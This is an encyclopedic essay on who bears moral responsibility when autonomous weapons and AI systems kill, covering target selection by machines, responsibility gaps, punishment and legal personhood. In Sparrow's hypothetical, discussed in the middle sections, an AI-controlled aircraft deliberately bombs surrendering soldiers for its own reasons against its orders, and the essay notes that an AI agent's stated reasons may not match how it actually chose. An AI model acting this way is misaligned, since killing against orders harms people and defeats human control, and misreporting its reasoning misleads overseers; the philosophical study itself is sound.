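# Moral responsibility for life-and-death decisions delegated to machines

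## What does it mean to delegate a lethal decision, and to be responsible for one?

People delegate a lethal decision to a machine when they leave part of the choice of whom or what to attack to a device or program. Examples include landmines, which explode under whoever steps on them; loitering munitions, which circle over an area until their sensors detect something that matches a stored description; and software that proposes targets for an officer to approve. Philosophers, lawyers and governments disagree about whether the machine, the people who built and used it, or nobody is responsible for the resulting deaths. They disagree partly over facts and values, and partly because "decision" and "responsible" each have several meanings, so people who use the same word are often talking about different things.

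### What passes to the machine

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The US Department of Defense uses almost the same words in its Directive 3000.09, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the department classifies weapons by the operator's role rather than by how advanced the technology is. In March 2026 the Service found that states still had no shared definition. By September a group of government experts had agreed on a characterisation of these weapons by consensus, according to its chairman, who spoke at the preparatory meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

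The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, uses a similar definition. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) describes weapons that, once a person switches them on, use force whenever sensor readings such as heat, shape, weight or speed fit a "target profile". A target profile is a general description of a kind of target, such as the radar signature of one type of military vehicle. A weapon can work this way without artificial intelligence.

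A mine is an autonomous weapon by that test, though the ICRC calls it an "unsophisticated" one. The soldier who lays it delegates the decision to a rule fixed in advance. The mine explodes if enough weight presses on its plate. The soldier can know this rule completely without knowing who will step on the mine.

A loitering munition does more of the targeting itself. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, describes how one such weapon, the Israeli-made Harpy, works. A crew can launch it into an area without knowing where any target is. It orbits, searches for radar emissions, compares what it detects with a library of hostile air-defence radars, and dives on a confirmed match. If the radar stops emitting, the Harpy breaks off the attack. Before the launch, people have judged that active enemy radars are lawful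 targets, assembled the library and set how close a match has to be. The weapon then selects the particular object to hit, a step Sari calls individuation. He points out that even if everyone agrees that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives, it may still be unclear whether the object in front of the sensor is a launcher or an ice-cream van. Another Israeli weapon, the SPICE-250, has a mode in which the machine does even more of the targeting. It learns the characteristics of target types before the strike and compares them with what its seeker detects, using visible features as a proxy for the facts that make an object a lawful target.

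Decision-support systems propose targets or actions that a human then approves or rejects, and the ICRC leaves them outside its definition of autonomous weapons. The person formally keeps the whole decision, but may know nothing about the target except what the software reports. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook, describes a hypothetical case in which a soldier in a room far from the war zone gives a drone a description of a terror suspect. The soldier looks at what the drone has found, which is information only the drone could supply, and orders it to fire. A manufacturing error has spoiled the search, and the wrong person dies.

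The ICRC objects to saying that weapons "decide" anything, since a human always decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack. Sari replies that any weapon which selects its own targets has to single out each one itself, because this must happen after launch. They disagree about what the law allows people to delegate to a machine, but their descriptions of what happens are compatible. A person decides to attack vehicles of a certain kind, in a certain area, for a certain time, and delegates to the machine the choice of which particular vehicle to strike and when.

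Military writers often describe the same arrangements by the human's place in a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, choosing it and firing. With a human in the loop, the system cannot use force until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system can attack on its own while a person supervises and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the system needs no further human involvement once activated, which the Pentagon treats as full autonomy.

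*Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on autonomous weapons, describes the difference between a human "on" the loop and "out of" the loop as one of degree. Its example is a sentry gun that fires at anything moving within an area but can be switched off by a commander. The entry classifies Phalanx, a US Navy gun for shooting down incoming missiles, as out of the loop because no human can monitor and react at the machine's speed. The ICRC describes close-in defensive weapons of this type as human-supervised because the user can cancel or suspend an attack. Both descriptions can be true of the same gun, and blame depends less on the label than on whether the supervisor has the time and information to use the off switch.

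### Five senses of "responsible"

The Cambridge chapter uses one example to distinguish three senses of "responsible". A scientist is carrying a glass tube of toxin through a laboratory when a fly gets in her eye. She stumbles, the tube breaks and colleagues die. She is causally responsible, because her stumble is part of the chain of events that led to the deaths. If she belonged to a terrorist group and dropped the tube on purpose, she would be morally responsible as well. She would be a fitting target of blame for the act and its outcome (or of praise, if the outcome were good), even if nobody actually blamed her. She also had role responsibility before anything went wrong, because her position gave her duties, such as checking the tubes for cracks and making sure the room was sealed.

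Two more senses of responsibility are institutional. Accountability is being obliged to explain and justify a decision to others, who may impose consequences. If a board of inquiry summons the director to explain the laboratory's safety procedures, she is accountable to the board, whether or not she did anything wrong. Liability is being legally required to suffer punishment or pay for a harm. A court might order the company that owns the laboratory to compensate the families, and some laws allow this even if nobody at the company was at fault.

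A person can be responsible in one of these senses and not in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes someone who causes an explosion by flipping a switch he had no reason to think dangerous. He is clearly causally responsible, but it is doubtful that he is blameworthy. According to the Cambridge chapter, moral responsibility requires some causal link, but a loose one is enough. For example, someone who orders a killing is part of its cause without touching the weapon.

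Official statements about weapons tend to blur these senses of responsibility. When the ICRC (2026) writes that humans "remain accountable" for judging whether an attack is lawful, it gives them a duty to make that judgment and an obligation to answer for how they made it. Whether they deserve blame for each wrongful death is a separate question, and the ICRC's 2025 paper expressly leaves aside the difficulties of holding users to account for harm.

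Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when a machine does harm that seems to call for blame, yet no one can fairly be blamed. The dispute over such gaps is about moral responsibility alone. The harm would still have causes, and people would still have duties. A legislature could also make someone legally liable for the harm, but that would not make it fair to blame a person who does not deserve it.

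### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually set two conditions for blaming a person for an action. The person must be able to understand the considerations that bear on the action, now usually called the knowledge (or epistemic) condition, and must be able to direct his or her own behaviour, called the control condition. On the standard view, each is necessary and the two together are sufficient. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, finds both conditions at the centre of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's work and traces them back at least to Aristotle.

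The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates the knowledge condition with John, who presses a button that starts a treadmill. Mary is standing on it, and she falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he acted freely but did not know what he was doing, and this seems to excuse him. The excuse weakens if his ignorance is his own fault, for example because he threw away the instruction booklet unread or ignored a sign above the button. Most philosophers hold that such culpable ignorance excuses only partly or not at all. A person can also know what is happening but lack control over it. If a stranger shoves John against the button, John may know exactly what it does and still not be to blame.

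Delegating to a machine can separate control over starting an action from control over its outcome. The crew of a loitering munition controls whether to launch it but may have no control over what it hits an hour later. Andreas Matthias and Robert Sparrow, the philosophers most closely associated with the responsibility gap, think that people can be fairly blamed only if they still control events after setting them in motion. The Cambridge chapter rejects this with the example of a driver who knows she has epilepsy, drives anyway, has a seizure and seriously injures a cyclist. She had no control over the wheel at the moment of the accident, but the chapter counts her as responsible because she knew of the risk, was able to weigh it and chose to drive. The example is a good reason to doubt that blame requires control at the last moment. But it makes responsibility depend almost entirely on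 what the driver knew, and the chapter concedes that there may be a responsibility gap where nobody could foresee the consequences.

Users can lack knowledge in more than one way. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* summary, the user of an autonomous weapon "does not choose, or even know" the specific target, or the exact time or place of the strike, which is also true of a mine. If machine learning allows the weapon's functioning to change after activation, the user may also be unable to predict or explain even what kind of thing it will attack. An officer using decision-support software is in the reverse position from the munition crew, because the officer controls the trigger up to the last second but can be wrong about the target.

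These examples also suggest why some philosophers treat knowledge as part of control and not as a separate condition for moral responsibility (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*), because someone who cannot tell what a system will do can hardly control it.

Philosophers disagree about how exact the foresight has to be. Michael Zimmerman and Manuel Vargas think the agent must have believed that exactly the kind of event that occurred could result, so John would have to have believed that Mary might break her arm. John Fischer and Neal Tognazzini, among others, think a more general belief is enough, for instance that someone might get hurt. Many writers require only that the agent could reasonably have foreseen the outcome. This disagreement matters a great deal for weapons with a known error rate.

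### The ambulance case

In a hypothetical case, a commander releases a batch of loitering munitions over enemy territory to destroy military vehicles. Nobody approves the individual strikes. The commander has read test results showing that the munitions misidentify 1 vehicle in 200. In one of the forty attacks that follow, a munition destroys an ambulance.

Suppose that each attack rests on one identification, that the error rate from the tests holds in the field, and that one error does not make another more likely. Each attack then has a probability of 0.995 of hitting what it should. The probability that all forty do so is 0.995 multiplied by itself forty times, about 0.82, and the probability of at least one wrong attack is

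1 − 0.995^40 ≈ 0.18, or about 18%.

The expected number of wrong attacks is 40 × 0.005 = 0.2, or an average of one for every five operations of this size. Over five such operations (200 attacks), the probability of at least one wrong attack rises to about 63%. The commander can therefore be nearly certain that any single attack will hit a military vehicle, but much less certain that all forty will. Nobody can say beforehand which attack will be wrong.

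Real operations would depart from these assumptions. If a software fault makes all the munitions mistake one model of ambulance for a troop carrier, the errors will cluster, with none in most operations and several in a few. The average stays at 0.2, but the chance of at least one error drops below 18%. The test figure may also be too low, since the ICRC considers autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in war, where an enemy tries to deceive or hack them.

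The commander controlled the release but not the strike on the ambulance, and knew that a vehicle of the wrong kind might be hit, but not which one or when. On the more general view of foresight, that knowledge is clearly enough. On the stricter view, it depends on how the event is described, because the commander foresaw "a civilian vehicle destroyed by mistake" but perhaps not "an ambulance destroyed". Even the stricter view requires foresight only of the kind of event, so the fact that nobody could have picked out the fatal attack is not an excuse by itself. Whether running an 18% risk was wrong in the first place is a separate question, which depends on what the operation was for and what else the commander could have used.

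How much blame the commander bears depends heavily on the test results. Suppose the manufacturer had concealed a true error rate of 1 in 20, which would have made the probability of at least one wrong attack about 87%. The commander would still be a cause of the deaths and would still owe superiors an explanation, but most of the blame would belong to the manufacturer, unless the commander had reason to distrust the figures and did not look into them.

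This kind of reasoning does not carry over easily to nuclear weapons, so they need separate treatment. An error rate describes a long run of similar attacks, and a commander who sees the first wrecked ambulance can ground the remaining munitions. A nuclear launch is a single decision, the harm from a mistake is very large, and the people deciding may have only minutes.

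## Can a machine be morally responsible for a killing?

In the ambulance case, the commander released the munitions, but one of them selected the ambulance. Few people would blame the munition, any more than they would blame a landmine. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines a machine that would be less absurd to blame. An aircraft controlled by an advanced artificial intelligence bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and made clear that they want to surrender. The machine does this for a reason, not because it has misidentified them or misread its orders. Perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or it means to frighten the soldiers looking on. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge.

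The machine causes these deaths, but that alone does not make it morally responsible for them. Philosophers call a being that can be morally responsible a moral agent.

### What moral agency requires

Knowledge and control determine whether someone is to blame for a particular act, but only a moral agent can be to blame for anything. A three-year-old may know that a button starts a treadmill and press it freely, and still not deserve the blame an adult would. Philosophers usually explain the difference by capacities the child has yet to develop, most often the capacities to respond to reasons, to understand wrongness, to act freely, and to understand and respond to blame.

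Suppose an army puts an armed drone under the control of a present-day AI agent, a program that uses a large language model to pursue a goal over many steps and operate other software. The agent best meets the condition of responsiveness to reasons, which is the ability to recognise considerations for and against an action and to act differently when they change. If it receives a report that the soldiers below have surrendered, it can call off the attack and cite the surrender. It may be less consistent than a conscientious officer, because rewording the same facts can change what it does. Its explanation may also not match the process that produced its choice. But people too are inconsistent and misreport their motives, so the difference seems to be one of degree.

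It is harder to say whether the agent understands wrongness. It can explain why killing people who have surrendered is wrong and apply the rule to new cases. A sceptic will reply that nobody can grasp what is wrong with inflicting pain without knowing what pain is like, and that a system which feels nothing knows only how the word "pain" relates to other words. This argument fails if it means that people can understand only the wrongs they have suffered, since someone born unable to feel physical pain can know that torture is wrong. But that person has presumably been afraid or lonely, and so knows what it is like for something to matter. The agent may have had no experiences at all, and there is no agreed way to find out. Brey (2014) expects that some future robots may be capable of moral deliberation but will probably still lack other features needed for full moral agency.

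In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, Hakli and Mäkelä (2019) argue that no robot, present or future, could act freely enough to be morally responsible, because robots are engineered and so cannot be autonomous in the sense that responsibility requires. Sparrow similarly holds that a fully autonomous agent acts on ends that it has, in some sense, chosen for itself. One objection is that nobody chooses their genes or upbringing either, yet adults are responsible for what they do even though their parents shaped their values. The best reply is that parents have much less control than engineers. Parents cannot specify a child's goals in detail or rewrite them later, whereas a developer can retrain a drone's software and an operator can give it new instructions before every mission. This is a good reason to deny that today's machines are free in the relevant sense, but a weaker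 reason to deny it of every possible machine. Engineers might one day build a system by fixing only some very general conditions for learning, and their influence would then be more like a parent's.

The idea that a responsible being must be open to blame comes mostly from the British philosopher P. F. Strawson's essay *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). Strawson described what he called reactive attitudes, such as resentment, gratitude and indignation, which are responses to the good or ill will that people show one another. To resent someone is to make a demand of them, which presupposes that they can understand the demand and answer it, for example by feeling guilty or by explaining that they meant no harm. People tend to suspend these attitudes toward small children or people in a severe psychosis and take what Strawson called the objective attitude, in which they manage, treat or train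 the person.

The present-day agent fares worst here. It can write an apology, but its developers could train it to write the same apology whether or not anything in it resembled remorse. When it does harm, the people in charge retrain it, restrict it or switch it off, which is to take a purely objective attitude towards it. The essay *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* gives a reason to think they are right to do so, arguing that praise and censure are rational responses only to beings that can experience states like pride and shame. Even if it became common for people to resent machines in earnest, that would not show that resentment was a fitting response to them.

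### Sparrow's argument from punishment

Sparrow reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. He says that to hold someone morally responsible is to regard them as a fitting target of blame or praise, and consequently of punishment or reward, so it must at least be possible to imagine punishing them. On the accounts of punishment he finds most plausible, the person punished must suffer. He argues that no existing or planned machine can suffer, so none can be morally responsible for what it does. *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (Oimann, 2023), a survey of the debate over lethal autonomous weapons, includes a version of this argument among the standard reasons for thinking that a machine cannot be responsible.

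Sparrow considers how someone might try to punish the aircraft that bombed the surrendering soldiers. Its owners could dock its wages if it earned any, confine it, send electric shocks through its damage sensors, or destroy it. These measures might satisfy a desire for revenge, but they would count as punishment only if the machine suffered in a way that people find morally compelling. A grieving relative of one of the soldiers would not accept that the machine was "suffering" because its gears needed oil or because it could no longer go online to play chess. Sparrow tests for such suffering by supposing that another aircraft turned out to have dropped the bomb. People would then have to feel that they had seriously wronged the punished machine and owed it recompense.

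A machine that passed this test would be a moral person, with claims on the people who sent it to war. Its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death, which would defeat the purpose of building it to fight without risking soldiers' lives. Sparrow believes that machines will never pass, though he does not try to prove it. The argument is part of his wider case against autonomous weapons, which Cogley, in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, calls the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection.

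Sparrow's argument is weakest where it links blame to suffering. An officer whom a brain injury has left unable to feel pain or distress might still reason as well as before, want to be promoted, and know why killing prisoners is wrong. If he had forty prisoners shot to please his superiors, a court could imprison him but could not make him suffer, and it would be strange to conclude that he was not to blame. Sparrow could answer that prison would still hurt the officer's interests by ending the career he cares about. But that replaces the capacity to suffer with a weaker requirement, the capacity to care about something. Sparrow allows that an intelligent robot would probably have internal states that function like desires, and that frustrating them might work as a kind of penalty. The disagreement is then about whether a machine with such states really cares about anything.

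Sparrow's discussion of child soldiers also suggests that the capacity to suffer matters less to moral responsibility than he thinks. Children can suffer, but he holds that they are not appropriate objects of punishment because they cannot understand the full moral significance of what they do, or the connection between the crime and the penalty. If a lack of understanding is enough to excuse a child, it may also be enough to excuse a machine, whether or not the machine can suffer.

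One could also drop the assumption that punishment has to hurt. Punishment has several purposes, and an army could achieve most of them with a drone. Grounding the drone stops it from killing again, retraining it changes how it will behave, and the cost of both gives its manufacturer a reason to build a better one. Only retribution, the idea that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, needs a being that can suffer. *Responsibility Before Freedom* (Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke, 2023) quotes the philosopher Daniel Tigard, who takes this view. He writes that artificial agents cannot suffer as humans do, but "they can and should suffer the consequences" of harmful behaviour, and might learn from their mistakes by a sort of reinforcement learning. But a garage does much the same to a car with faulty brakes. It takes the car off the road, fixes the brakes and complains to the manufacturer, and nobody thinks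 the car was to blame. Such measures can be worth taking against a machine, but their success is not evidence that the machine is responsible.

### Moral agents without minds

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes two responses to the difficulties that computers raise. Some writers reconsider what moral agency is, and others rethink responsibility itself. The best-known attempt to reconsider moral agency is *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), by Floridi and Sanders. They propose separating being a source of moral good or evil from being responsible for it, which philosophers have usually treated together. They argue that a machine can be a source of moral good or evil without free will, mental states or responsibility.

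Their argument depends on what they call a level of abstraction, the set of features an observer chooses to consider. At a given level, something is an agent if it is interactive (it responds to its surroundings by changing its state), autonomous (it can also change state without a stimulus) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which it changes state). One of their examples is a machine made of about 300 matchboxes that learns to play noughts and crosses. Each box stands for a position on the board, and the coloured beads inside it stand for possible moves. The operator draws a bead at random to choose each of the machine's moves. After a loss the operator removes the beads that led to it, and after a win adds more of the winning beads, until the machine no longer loses. An observer who watches a single game sees no adaptation, but one who watches a whole tournament sees the machine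 learn, and at that level it is an agent. An observer who can also see the boxes and the operating instructions sees it only following a fixed rule, and at that level it is not an agent.

Floridi and Sanders count an agent as a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. Two agents in a hospital might both take in data about a patient, make flexible decisions and learn from earlier treatments, yet one kills the patient and the other cures her. One agent is human and the other is software, but this description doesn't show which. If the human counts as a moral agent under that description, it seems arbitrary to exclude the software. Floridi and Sanders call such machines accountable in an unusual sense, meaning that they are identifiable sources of good or evil without being expected to explain themselves.

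One advantage of this view is that an investigator can say that a drone did something evil, and look for the cause in the drone, without first solving the problem of consciousness. The view also covers animals and organisations, which can do good or harm whatever goes on inside them. Philosophers usually call it "mindless morality" and still debate it. *A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory* (Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri, 2026) assesses whether it justifies attributing moral agency to AI.

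Floridi and Sanders's account does not show that a machine can be blamed, and they do not claim that it does. It is also an awkward guide to fault. They define a morally good agent as one whose actions all stay within a threshold, and an evil agent as one that violates it at least once. If the threshold forbids attacks on ambulances, then the loitering munition that hit the ambulance was evil and the other thirty-nine were good, although all forty ran the same software and the others may never have come across an ambulance. Agency also depends on what the observer can see, so a munition that counts as an agent for the soldiers beneath it may not count as one for the engineer who has read its code.

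### The comparison with companies

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Christian List, a philosopher at LMU Munich, makes the stronger claim that under certain conditions an AI system could be responsible in its own right, much as a company can.

List starts from the claim that some organised groups are agents. An intentional agent represents how things are and how it would like them to be, and can act on both representations. Firms and governments seem to fit this description, and social scientists cannot explain how these organisations behave without attributing beliefs and goals to them. List takes this as a provisional reason to think that the beliefs and goals are real, just as physicists believe in electromagnetic fields because they need them to explain what they observe.

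Groups of this kind can also do wrong that exceeds the combined wrongs of their members. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the company's safety procedures were terrible and the company was sloppy from top to bottom, but the courts did not hold anyone responsible to a degree that seemed to match what had happened. List thinks that treating the company itself as responsible might have avoided this. He defends the same conclusion about organised groups in general, provided they qualify as moral agents, in an earlier chapter, *Group Responsibility* (List 2019).

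One might object that whatever a company does, its members do. List's answer draws on formal results about voting. Suppose, for example, that three officers on a targeting board must decide whether to approve a strike on a building. The rules allow the strike only if the building is an arms depot, no civilians are inside, and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. The board votes on each condition separately.

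| | Arms depot? | No civilians? | Military advantage? | Should the strike go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Officer B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Officer C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Board | Yes (2–1) | Yes (2–1) | Yes (2–1) | Yes |

Each condition wins a majority, so the board approves a strike that all three officers think is wrong. The officers may still be to blame for working under such a procedure, or for failing to object to the result, but the judgement that the strike should go ahead belongs to the board and not to any of them.

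List applies the same reasoning to machines. Once a system is autonomous enough, it is a new agent, distinct from the people who designed and operate it. Those people are responsible for its actions only to the extent that they knowingly designed it, operated it or authorised its use, and they may all have done so with proper care. List admits that he has no theorem about AI to match the ones about groups, but he thinks he does not need one. A group's beliefs depend entirely on its members' beliefs, so someone could suspect that the group is nothing more than its members. That suspicion does not arise for an AI system, because human beliefs only influence what it does.

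List holds that an agent must also have moral agency to be responsible, and he does not claim that existing systems have it. He does not require consciousness for responsibility. He says that machines might deserve a stronger moral status if they became conscious, but he treats that as a separate question. Sparrow, by contrast, holds that we could wrong anything we could hold responsible.

The best argument for leaving consciousness out of the test for moral responsibility is that nobody can inspect another person's mind, so people judge whether others understand right and wrong by what they say and do. If a machine reliably recognised wrongs, refused to commit them, gave good reasons and tried to put right the harm it had done, then refusing to hold it responsible because it might not be conscious would set it a test that no human has to pass. The reply is that behaviour is better evidence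 of consciousness in humans. People have similar bodies and histories, so each of us has grounds for thinking that another person's remorse is like our own. A language model has learned from human writing that includes a great many apologies, and would probably produce convincing ones whether or not it felt anything.

The comparison with companies is also weak where List thinks it is strongest. People make up a company, whereas they only build and operate an AI system. List takes this difference to show that the machine may be the more independent of the two, but it is also why blaming a company makes sense. When a newspaper condemns a ferry company, people in the company understand the accusation, can feel ashamed of what it did, and can change how it works. The company can therefore answer blame through its members, but a drone has none and would need the capacity itself.

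List would permit autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have made them moral agents or some person or organisation has agreed in advance to take on the liability. Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, objects that requiring machines to be moral agents is too demanding, given the technical obstacles and the other ways of checking a system's quality. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke object that even if a future system became a moral agent, this would not address the harm machines cause today.

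### Legal persons

A legal system can treat something as a person without anyone believing that it has a mind. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, who work mainly at Google DeepMind, propose using this flexibility for AI. They describe personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies confer to solve practical problems. A society can confer only those that serve its purposes. For example, it might let an AI agent sign contracts and face sanctions without giving it a vote.

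Leibo and colleagues take their main precedent from maritime law. A shipowner may live abroad or hide behind a chain of shell companies, so courts allow a claimant to sue the ship itself. If no owner defends the case, the court can seize the ship and sell it to pay the claim. Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, a court could seize its money or "arrest" its software. They also discuss the Whanganui River in New Zealand, which has been a legal person since 2017. The law recognises the river as an ancestor of the local Māori people, who have a duty to look after it, without claiming that the river is conscious.

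These examples show that legal personhood can be a practical device for settling claims, and that it has little to do with blame. A court that sells a ship does not suppose that the ship deserved it. Leibo and colleagues would resist this contrast, because they regard the distinction between natural and legal persons as a relic of the search for essences and hold that communities confer every form of personhood, including the moral kind. That may be a good way to design institutions, but communities can be mistaken about whom to blame, as they were when they put animals on trial. If blameworthiness is only a status that a community confers, it is hard to explain what their mistake was.

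The distinction matters most in criminal law. Money from a drone's account could compensate the families of the soldiers it killed whether or not the drone deserved to lose it, but a murder conviction condemns the person convicted. As Oimann notes, criminal law is a practice of holding people responsible for wrongs they have committed, so criminal liability usually presupposes moral responsibility. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke would also object to separating the parts of the bundle too freely. In their view, nothing can have a right to act freely in society unless it recognises the same right in others and is open to blame for violating it. Machines do not meet this condition, so they act only on a freedom that their users lend them.

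### Would a responsible machine relieve anyone?

If engineers one day built a weapon that met every condition of moral agency, the people who sent it into battle might seem less responsible for what it did. Sparrow says that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for its actions. List writes of the "total amount of responsibility" that people might like to attribute for a harm, and of the shortfall when the humans involved cannot bear all of it. Both ways of talking suggest that blame is a fixed amount, so that one party bears less if another bears more.

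Two people can each be fully to blame for the same death. Suppose that two people, each fully intending to murder a third, together hold him under water until he drowns. Each knows what he is doing, means to do it and does it. These are the things that make a lone murderer blameworthy, and the other man's guilt does not alter any of them. If blame were a fixed sum divided among the killers, a murderer could reduce his share to a tenth by recruiting nine accomplices. Compensation, by contrast, is a fixed sum. If a court awards the family €100,000, the family can collect it only once, so whatever one murderer pays reduces what it can still collect from the other.

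An officer who orders a soldier to shoot prisoners is no less guilty because the soldier is a responsible adult who should have refused. The same would be true if the officer gave the order to a responsible machine. If the machine killed the prisoners against orders, and nobody could have foreseen it, the officer would be much less to blame, or not at all. But the officer's excuse would be ignorance and lack of control, which would be equally valid if the machine were a mindless device with a hidden fault. The commander in the ambulance case knowingly took a risk, and whether the risk was justified does not depend on whether the munition was a moral agent.

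List's argument about the ferry does not need the idea of a total amount of blame. The company was at fault in a way that none of its members was, which is a reason to blame the company as well as them. It does not make a manager who ignored a safety warning any less to blame.

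## If the machine is not responsible, is anyone?

If it makes no sense to blame the munition that hit the ambulance, we might instead blame the people who built it or the commander who released it. Matthias and Sparrow argue that once machines become autonomous enough, nobody can fairly blame these people either. Matthias described the problem in 2004 in what John Danaher, a lecturer at the University of Galway, calls "an obscure article in an obscure journal" (The Irish Times, 2023). It has since become one of the most discussed questions in the ethics of AI.

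### Machines that learn

Matthias's *The responsibility gap* begins with how people usually assign responsibility for machines. The manufacturer specifies what a machine will do when used properly, and the operator who switches it on accepts responsibility for the results. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects a candle to do that. This division is fair because each party is responsible for what it could foresee and control.

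Matthias thinks this stops working when a machine keeps learning in use. He imagines a Mars rover that films the ground, records how hard each stretch was to cross, and uses those records to choose its route. The rover drives into a hole. The operator on Earth gave no command that sent it there. The programmer wrote a sound program, but the rover chose its path from what it had learned on Mars. In another example, a lift learns the traffic patterns of an office building by trial and error, so it has to make some mistakes. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over machines like these to be responsible for everything they do. He thinks society cannot realistically give them up, so he expects the gap to widen.

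The argument is strongest for machines that keep changing after delivery. Engineers can instead freeze a weapon's software before it leaves the factory, and testers can then measure how often it makes mistakes, as they did with the munitions in the ambulance case. Matthias replies in a footnote that statistics do not settle who is responsible. Even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, he says, that is no guarantee against errors. But people can be to blame for risks they know only as statistics. A driver who overtakes on blind bends is to blame when he hits someone, even though he may get away with it 97 times out of 100.

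One of Matthias's examples suggests a better answer. A program looks for lung cancer in places that have no pathologist. Its designers have made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which also makes false alarms more common, so some healthy people receive a frightening diagnosis. Matthias thinks the programmers are not responsible for the false alarms if everyone knows the program's limits, and he remarks that society has accepted a risky technology because its benefits outweigh the risks. That seems right, but it means that people decided to run the risk, and others can ask them whether that decision was reasonable.

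### Sparrow's argument in full

Sparrow applied similar reasoning to weapons in 2007. His argument has seven steps:

1. Fighting justly requires that someone can fairly answer for each death.
2. When an autonomous weapon kills someone wrongly, the only candidates are the programmer, the commander who sent it into battle, and the machine.
3. The programmer is not responsible, because he or she could neither predict nor control what the weapon chose to do.
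4. The commander is not responsible, because the orders did not determine what the weapon chose to do.
5. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish it.
6. So nobody is responsible for the death.
7. So it is wrong to use such weapons in war.

Sparrow gives several reasons why someone must be responsible for deaths in war. Killing enemy soldiers without anyone being answerable treats them like vermin. The relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and what the reasons were. The rules of war also apply to people, and courts could not enforce them if nobody was responsible for breaking them. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen and that sometimes nobody is responsible for a death, but he objects to weapons that normally have this result. He objects to anti-personnel mines partly because nobody who lays them takes responsibility for deciding who dies.

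He gives two reasons not to hold the programmers responsible. The manufacturer may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case whoever sends it into battle accepts that risk. And if the weapon learns from experience, blaming its programmers would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Armies prefer to hold the commander responsible, as they do when artillery shells land off target. Sparrow accepts this for weapons that are merely unpredictable. He rejects it for weapons that choose their own targets, because the commander would then take the blame for a choice he or she did not control. By this reasoning, the commander is responsible in the ambulance case, because a munition that only misidentifies a vehicle now and then is much more like a stray shell than like the aircraft that bombed surrendering soldiers for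 reasons of its own.

Sparrow compares the more advanced machines to child soldiers. A ten-year-old with a rifle makes choices that his commander does not control, but he is too young to be responsible for them. The difficulty arises because the child decides, not because children are unreliable. A child assassin might be more likely to kill the right person than a bomb dropped from a great height. Sparrow thinks that advanced weapons would also be too autonomous for anyone else to be responsible for their choices, but not autonomous enough to be responsible themselves. An army could declare the commander responsible, but that would be unfair to the commander, and leaving nobody responsible would be unfair to the dead.

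### The people in command

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, draw the opposite lesson from child soldiers. They accept that nobody may be fully responsible for some killings by children, such as the murder of James Bulger, a British toddler, by two ten-year-old boys in 1993, assuming that the boys' parents could not have foreseen it. But they hold Joseph Kony and his lieutenants responsible for killings committed by the children of the Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group led by Kony that has abducted and armed children in Uganda and neighbouring countries. Simpson and Müller think this would be true even if the children's task were legitimate, just as someone who lets a learner driver take a car out alone is negligent even though there is nothing wrong with driving.

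The comparison with a learner driver works as long as the machine is not up to its job. When a learner passes her driving test, she takes over responsibility for her driving from her instructor. A weapon could pass every test an army set and still be unable to take over responsibility from anyone. Either the people who send it out would then remain responsible for all its mistakes, or nobody would be responsible for some of them.

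Schulzke (2013), in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, bases his argument on the military chain of command, which distributes responsibility among people at different levels and limits what each of them may decide. He argues that if an army uses autonomous weapons as agents within this hierarchy, responsibility for what the weapons do belongs to their creators and to their military and civilian superiors. In the ambulance case, these might include the engineers who trained the software, the minister who approved its purchase and the commander who released the munitions.

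Oimann objects that this may blame commanders merely for their position. A commander normally trains her soldiers and gets to know them, whereas a weapon's behaviour depends largely on developers she may never have met. It is also hard to say how much she ought to know about software that even experts cannot fully predict. This is a good reason to think that being in command is not enough for blame. The minister, the engineers and the commander may still have to answer for their own decisions, but anyone who defends the chain of command has to explain what a commander controls.

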